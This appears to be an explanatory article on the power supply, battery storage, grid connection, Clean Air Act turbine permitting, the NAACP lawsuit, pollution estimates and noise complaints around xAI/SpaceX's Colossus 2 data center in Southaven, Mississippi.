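A large training job makes unusual demands on a power plant. Thousands of GPUs calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step. Electricity use rises during the calculation and falls during the exchange, so a whole building's load can swing within seconds. If a fault stops the job, most of the load can disappear at once.

Turbines can't adjust their fuel as quickly as demand can change. If demand suddenly falls, a turbine has more power than it needs and speeds up. If demand jumps, the turbine slows down. This changes the frequency of the current, and a large enough change makes protective equipment disconnect. Batteries react in a fraction of a second, absorbing power when demand drops and releasing it when demand rises, so the load on the turbines stays much steadier.

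Smoothing these swings takes a lot of battery power but very little stored energy. If a 1 GW load falls by 300 MW for one second, the batteries have to absorb 300 megajoules, or 0.083 megawatt-hours, about 2 percent of what a single Megapack can hold. But they have to absorb it at a rate of 300 MW, which would take nearly 160 Megapacks at 1.9 MW each.

Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* reported that a satellite image from July 2026 showed 720 Megapacks at SpaceXAI's site. Company and utility executives called the installation the nation's biggest battery. Each Megapack holds roughly 4 to 5 megawatt-hours, depending on the version, so 720 would store about 2.9 to 3.6 gigawatt-hours (GWh). In early November, Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that crews were already installing 5.9 GWh at Colossus 2, with more to come.

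xAI had spent about $1 billion on Megapacks since 2024, including $269 million in April 2026 alone, according to Electrek's *SpaceX’s xAI just bought another $269M of Tesla Megapacks*.

Fully charged, the July batteries could power a 1 GW load for around three hours or a little more, and 5.9 GWh of batteries could power it for almost six. That is enough to keep the GPUs running through many equipment failures, or while the site stops drawing from the grid on a hot afternoon. This makes the site easier for TVA to supply, because its demand peaks usually last a few hours.

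Batteries can't make up for a permanent shortage of generation, because something has to recharge them. If the site were 300 MW short around the clock, it would need an extra 7.2 GWh every day. A 5.9 GWh battery would run out in less than 20 hours, and the turbines would have no spare power to recharge it.

### The connection to TVA

Colossus 2 was on course to outgrow its temporary turbines. Epoch AI's June 2026 estimate of 946 MW of IT power implies a total of about 1,140 to 1,420 MW with cooling, which July's 1,775 MW turbine fleet could cover. But Epoch AI projects 1,531 MW of IT power for February 2027, which with cooling would exceed the fleet's capacity.

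xAI had been discussing a grid supply since at least May 2025, when MLGW was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. In August 2026 the company asked TVA to supply the campus directly, as reported by Hardiman, in *SpaceXAI asks for more power*. TVA's board approved a load of more than 100 MW on August 20 for MZX Tech, the SpaceX subsidiary that owns the site. The board didn't disclose the full amount. "More than 100 MW" may reveal very little, because that is simply the level above which a customer needs TVA's approval, according to West Kentucky Star's *TVA board meets in Murray; approves more power for Musk supercomputer*.

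SpaceXAI is to build the necessary lines and transformers and will pay TVA's new rate for data centers, which is 10 percent higher. Data centers must also pay far more for access to the wider grid, according to Hardiman's *TVA hikes electric rates on Memphis data centers*. TVA's chief executive, Mike Skaggs, said the changes were meant to protect other customers.

On November 29 Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to TVA "at half a megavolt" (500 kilovolts), which would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". TVA posted the same day that the site was now on its grid and mentioned its large batteries. But TVA has not confirmed Musk's figure or said how much power it can deliver now, according to *SpaceX吉瓦级数据中心正式接入TVA电网 马斯克称将新增近1吉瓦供电* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 东方财富网.

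The voltage makes Musk's claim plausible. A line needs less current to carry the same power at a higher voltage. At 500 kilovolts, a gigawatt takes only about 1,150 amperes in each of the three conductors, which lines of this kind routinely carry. But the line's rating doesn't determine how much electricity TVA has agreed to supply, or at what hours.

A gigawatt is also two-thirds of the output of the gas plant that TVA doesn't expect to bring online until 2032. TVA may be able to spare that much for most of the year and ask SpaceXAI to use its batteries when demand peaks. The 2024 agreement for Colossus 1 worked this way, but TVA hasn't published comparable terms for Colossus 2. Neither Musk nor TVA has given a date for the full gigawatt.

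Grid power is meant to supplement the Southaven plant. SpaceX has disclosed that it plans to use a dedicated gas plant as the main source and draw a growing share from the grid, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026).

### Will there be enough power in mid-2027?

SpaceX has agreed with Mississippi's regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. Epoch AI projects that Colossus 2 will by then have at least 1,531 MW of IT power, which means a total of roughly 1,840 to 2,300 MW with cooling. The balance depends mainly on TVA:

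| Supply in July 2027 | Capacity | Compared with full demand |
|---|---|---|
| All 41 permanent turbines | 1,240 MW | 600 to 1,060 MW short |
| The same, plus 100 MW from TVA | 1,340 MW | 500 to 960 MW short |
| The same, plus 1,000 MW from TVA | 2,240 MW | from 60 MW short to 400 MW spare |

Demand may be closer to the higher end of the range. In June, when the turbines had a capacity of around 1,300 MW, Epoch AI estimated that the power equipment on site could support about 900 MW of IT power. At the same ratio, 1,531 MW of IT power would need about 2,200 MW of supply, which is almost exactly what all 41 turbines and a full gigawatt from TVA would provide.

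The table also assumes that SpaceXAI finishes the permanent plant on time. If it completed only the 27 turbines under construction in July 2026, the plant would supply between 630 and 1,010 MW, depending on the turbine models. Even with a gigawatt from TVA, the site would have about 1,630 to 2,010 MW. This could cover average use, which is well below capacity, but SpaceXAI might have to limit the load at busy times.

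The additional 660,000 GPUs in Musk's plan for Colossus 2 would bring IT power to nearly 2,400 MW and total demand to at least 2,880 MW, about 640 MW above the best case in the table. The Doosan turbines could fill that gap if they arrived in time and had a permit.

SpaceX has a similar problem across its other sites. Knuhtsen and colleagues have identified more than 9 GW of data center capacity coming online for the company, but only a little over 8 GW of power under its management. They observe that SpaceX often finds power while construction is under way. That approach worked at Colossus 1 and has worked so far at Colossus 2, but both times xAI could bring in more temporary turbines. In Southaven, the company now has to replace those turbines while the data center is still growing. Its most realistic options are to secure most of the promised gigawatt from TVA, switch on new GPUs more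 slowly, or persuade the regulator to let some turbines stay.

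## Permits, pollution, noise and the court cases

A federal court may decide how long the temporary turbines in Southaven can run. The Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, requires a permit before anyone builds a large stationary source of pollution, and xAI installed these turbines without one. The company and Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ, say that a turbine on a trailer is a mobile source and needs no permit, while the NAACP says the turbines are a power plant.

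### When is a turbine "mobile"?

The Clean Air Act works largely through implementation plans that each state writes. Once the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved a plan, governments and private citizens can enforce it in federal court. Mississippi's plan requires a construction permit for any new stationary source. A source that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant also needs a stricter permit, called a Prevention of Significant Deterioration permit. The applicant has to show by computer modeling that the source won't push local air pollution over national limits, and has to install the best available pollution controls. For gas turbines, these usually include an exhaust catalyst that can remove over 90 percent of the nitrogen oxides.

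xAI's exemption comes from a short exchange of letters, which the plaintiffs quote in NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). On July 25, 2025, xAI told MDEQ that it planned to install temporary turbines. MDEQ replied four days later, in two paragraphs. It called the turbines "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each would be on the site for less than 12 months. Construction had begun by August 1.

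xAI asked first, and the state's permitting agency, MDEQ, told it in writing that it could go ahead. That might reduce a fine. But the plaintiffs argue that a company is liable under the Clean Air Act whatever its intentions, and that MDEQ has no authority to waive the permit requirement, according to Bloomberg Law's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center*.

Mississippi's plan exempts mobile sources without defining them, so the plaintiffs rely on EPA's definition, which covers motor vehicles, nonroad vehicles and nonroad engines. The turbines aren't vehicles, so they could only be nonroad engines, a category the plaintiffs associate with small portable generators. That category excludes any engine subject to EPA's emission standards for new stationary sources, and those standards cover gas turbines of this size. The smallest turbines in Southaven are almost 100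 feet long, weigh more than 200,000 pounds and stand on concrete pads.

The plaintiffs say that no exemption exists for "temporary" facilities. Mississippi's plan allows the state to issue a permit valid in several places to facilities that stay at a site only for a time, but those facilities still need a permit.

When EPA revised its emission standards in January 2026, it wrote that a stationary turbine may sit on a vehicle for portability, and that it had historically treated even portable turbines as stationary sources. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that this appears to contradict the position the federal government later took in court. Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs, goes further in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, writing that EPA "ruled such turbines require permits". That is a reasonable inference, but the rule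 sets emission standards and doesn't order any particular plant to get a permit.

### Permits on both sides of the state line

xAI ran turbines at Colossus 1 in Memphis for about a year before it had a permit. The Shelby County Health Department issued one in July 2025 for 15 turbines, fewer than half of the 35 that opponents had counted from the air that spring. Opponents appealed the permit.

The Memphis permit requires the best available controls, including exhaust catalysts. It also creates a difficulty for xAI in Southaven, less than ten miles away, where the company installed some turbines of the same model. According to MDEQ, those turbines didn't need a permit, even though the same model needed one in Memphis. xAI can argue that it meant to keep the Southaven turbines for a shorter time, but that defense depends on an exemption for temporary sources that the plaintiffs say doesn't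 exist.

xAI followed the normal procedure for the permanent plant in Southaven. Its subsidiary MZX Tech applied for a permit in August 2025 and revised the application in January 2026. The state held a hearing in February and issued the permit for 41 turbines on March 11. Opponents appealed in April. The permit doesn't cover the temporary turbines, and under Mississippi's rules a later permit doesn't release a company from liability for building without one.

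MDEQ's 12-month exemption was also running out. Eighteen turbines were on site by the end of August 2025, so their exemption ended in the summer of 2026. On July 30, 2026, the state ordered the removal of all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. xAI told an appeals court in October that the order sets an enforceable retirement date for each turbine and that "nearly a dozen" had already been removed, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

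Based on those numbers, some turbines appear to have stayed past the original limit. If xAI had removed 11 turbines by October 12, at least seven of the first 18 were still there after more than a year, unless it had replaced them earlier. The order may allow this, but keeping turbines that long weakens the argument that they needed no permit because each would leave within 12 months.

### NAACP v. X.AI

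The NAACP and its Mississippi branch gave the required 60 days' notice of their lawsuit on February 13, 2026, and filed it on April 14. They accuse xAI and MZX Tech of breaking Mississippi's plan, the federal permit rules for large sources and separate rules on toxic pollutants. They want the court to stop the turbines until the company has permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

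The penalties would matter much less to SpaceX than a shutdown. One violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $45 million, slightly more than one day of Anthropic's rent for Colossus. Even if the court counted 27 turbines as separate violations, the yearly total would be around $1.2 billion, about one month's rent.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the turbines while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the plaintiffs are likely to win, whether they face harm that money can't repair, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would cause xAI, and what the public interest requires. She scheduled a hearing for August 24, but according to xAI it had still not taken place by mid-October.

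#### The Justice Department steps in

On June 15 the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. No US administration had done this before in a citizen suit against a private company, according to *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits* from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

The Justice Department set out its reasoning in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026). The Act allows the federal government to join any citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". A party that joins has the same rights as an original party, and a plaintiff can normally drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint. The department also argued that the Constitution gives the executive branch the power to enforce federal law, and that the NAACP was seeking penalties payable only to the US Treasury.

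The department's argument is weak where it moves from dropping its own claims to dropping someone else's. It relied on *Polansky*, a 2023 Supreme Court decision about the government's power to end a whistleblower's fraud suit. The NAACP replied that *Polansky* involved a law with different wording. The Clean Air Act also already lets the government block a citizen suit by bringing its own case and pursuing it diligently, so it would be odd if the government could also block one by refusing to enforce the law.

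The department noted that the Clean Water Act, the Endangered Species Act and other environmental laws have similar provisions, so a win in the Southaven case could let it end citizen suits under those laws too.

The original motion did not include EPA administrator Lee Zeldin. The Justice Department added his support in July to correct an apparent mistake, according to *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026).

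#### Does the military need these turbines?

The department attached a declaration from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said Grok was one of only three advanced AI models suitable for critical work on both secret and top-secret networks. He wrote that it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours in one operation. In October xAI told the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, that the military was using Grok for targeting in a current conflict. The company warned that Grok "would effectively cease to function" under an injunction.

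The declaration is good evidence that the military uses Grok, but weaker evidence that it needs all of the Southaven turbines. Much of the computing capacity goes to SpaceX's tenants, and xAI told the Fifth Circuit that the Southaven facilities also support Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. If it lost turbines, the company could presumably reserve its remaining power for military work, though cutting other uses first might break contracts. The grid connection that Musk announced in late November would also make a total shutdown less likely, if it delivers anything close to the promised gigawatt.

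The Justice Department said its reasons for wanting the case dismissed were not for the judge to review. Those reasons matter more for the injunction request, where she has to consider the public interest.

Mississippi said a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption" to its economy. In a letter to the court, Governor Tate Reeves cited about $20 billion of investment by xAI, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. This is a large commitment for one state, but the figure is a poor guide to jobs or tax revenue because most of the money goes to chip suppliers elsewhere.

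#### The October rulings

The department appealed to the Fifth Circuit without waiting for a written decision, arguing that Judge Debra M. Brown's delay was in effect a refusal to let it join the case. It also asked for a pause in the case. As of October 12, the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument.

Brown ruled on October 20, or on October 19 according to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). She let the government join the case but held that it could not end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The appeal may have lost much of its purpose, since the department had said the judge was denying it a place in the case, and it now had one.

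Three days later the department filed a claim against the NAACP. The department wants Brown to declare that the right to join a citizen suit includes the right to dismiss it, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026). This is largely the argument she had just rejected. The department also filed the claim because the court had told EPA to submit a formal pleading.

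On October 30 Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's plan. She found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but that this view didn't bind the court. She also rejected the argument that citizen suits are unconstitutional, reasoning that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves and don't exercise the government's power.

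The decision takes away xAI's main legal defense, but Brown has not yet found that the company broke the law, as Bot Mutiny notes in *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The NAACP still has to prove its factual claims, including how much the turbines could emit. Brown also hasn't ruled on whether the pollution has harmed anyone, what penalty xAI should pay or whether the turbines must stop. The latest public accounts of the case, from October and early November, report no decision on the injunction or the Fifth Circuit appeal.

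### How much pollution?

The best-known figures are for potential emissions, the amount a plant could release if it ran at full capacity all year. Actual emissions are lower. The law uses potential emissions to decide whether a plant is a major source because regulators must decide before construction.

| Southaven turbines, tons per year | Nitrogen oxides | Carbon monoxide | Fine particles | Formaldehyde |
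|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 temporary turbines | 1,733 | 588 | 182 | 19 |
| 33 temporary turbines | 2,508 | 837 | 236 | not given |
| Allegation reported in November 2026 | over 5,000 | not given | not given | 47 |
| Permanent plant | about 425 | not given | not given | not given |

The plaintiffs' engineering expert calculated the figures for 27 and 33 turbines from manufacturers' specifications, except for the formaldehyde figure, which comes from Earthjustice. The largest figures appear in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, which describes them in its headline as amounts the plant "allegedly emits". They are probably also potential emissions, because the plaintiffs' earlier totals were.

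Adding six turbines to the first 27 raised potential nitrogen oxide emissions by 45 percent. The new turbines were bigger, and only the 14 smallest of the 33 had adequate controls, according to the plaintiffs. The permanent plant is projected to emit about 0.34 tons of nitrogen oxides a year per megawatt of capacity, compared with 3.5 tons for the first 27 temporary turbines. This tenfold difference is about what one would expect from exhaust catalysts, and indicates how much pollution control the exemption allowed xAI to avoid.

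The plant is probably the largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, as the NAACP claims. In its brief, the NAACP compares the 1,733 tons that 27 turbines could emit with the 743 tons that the next-largest source reported emitting. This compares potential emissions with actual ones, but the turbines would pass 743 tons at 43 percent of their potential, and they supply a data center that runs day and night.

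#### Modeled and measured effects

Nitrogen oxides irritate the airways and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Fine particles increase the risk of heart and lung disease, and formaldehyde can cause cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile from the plant, and an elementary school is about a mile away, according to Earthjustice.

How much of this pollution people breathe depends on wind, chimney height and distance, so companies have to model it. MZX Tech's own modeling for the permanent plant showed effects above "significant impact levels" as far as 20 kilometers away. These levels are screening thresholds. Exceeding one means that a plant contributes enough pollution to need closer study, not that the air is unsafe or breaks national limits. The plaintiffs argue that the dirtier temporary turbines must have worse effects, which is likely for nitrogen oxides.

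xAI told the Fifth Circuit that monitoring data and expert modeling show that the turbines have not caused violations of federal air standards and won't do so. It added that the area officially meets those standards for ozone, nitrogen dioxide and fine particles. In a press release, the NAACP described the same area as already failing national smog standards, and cited "F" grades for ozone that the American Lung Association gave both counties in 2026. These grades are the association's own and don't determine an area's legal status, so xAI is right about the official designation. An area can have many smoggy days and still keep that status.

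Neither point shows how much harm the turbines do. Ozone forms from the emissions of many sources, including traffic, so a poor grade doesn't show what one plant contributed. Air that meets the standards can still be harmful. The plaintiffs cite a federal court's finding that fine particles have no known safe level and that any increase in exposure adds some risk of death.

Measurements near Colossus 1 in Memphis are also inconclusive. In 2025, researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, used satellite data and found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels around the site were 79 percent higher than before xAI arrived, but peak levels indicate little about average exposure. The city tested the air for two days in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it measured, but it did not measure ozone. Such a short test can also easily miss the hours when the wind carries exhaust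 toward a neighborhood.

### Noise

In June 2026, Southaven residents filed a separate proposed class action over noise against xAI and SpaceX in federal court. They say the power plant has reduced the value of their homes and their quality of life, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. They also claim that the noise affects more than 10,000 people, KFYI's *Mississippi Residents Sue SpaceX, xAI Over Power Plant Noise* (2026) reported, but the court has not tested that number.

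Residents described migraines, ringing ears and sleepless nights in CBS News' *Mississippi homeowners blame a noisy data center plant for sleepless nights*, published in July. The mayor advised them to "consider selling". The residents are suing partly because they say the noise has lowered the value of their homes, which would make that advice hard to follow.

Also in July, the companies asked the court to throw out several of the claims, saying these rested on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*. Planetizen's *I can't live in this* (2026) reported that complaints about constant noise were continuing in October.

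The noise dispute could well outlast the permit dispute, because the permanent turbines will be on the same site as the temporary ones. An air permit limits a turbine's emissions but not its noise, so a permitted turbine can still keep people awake.
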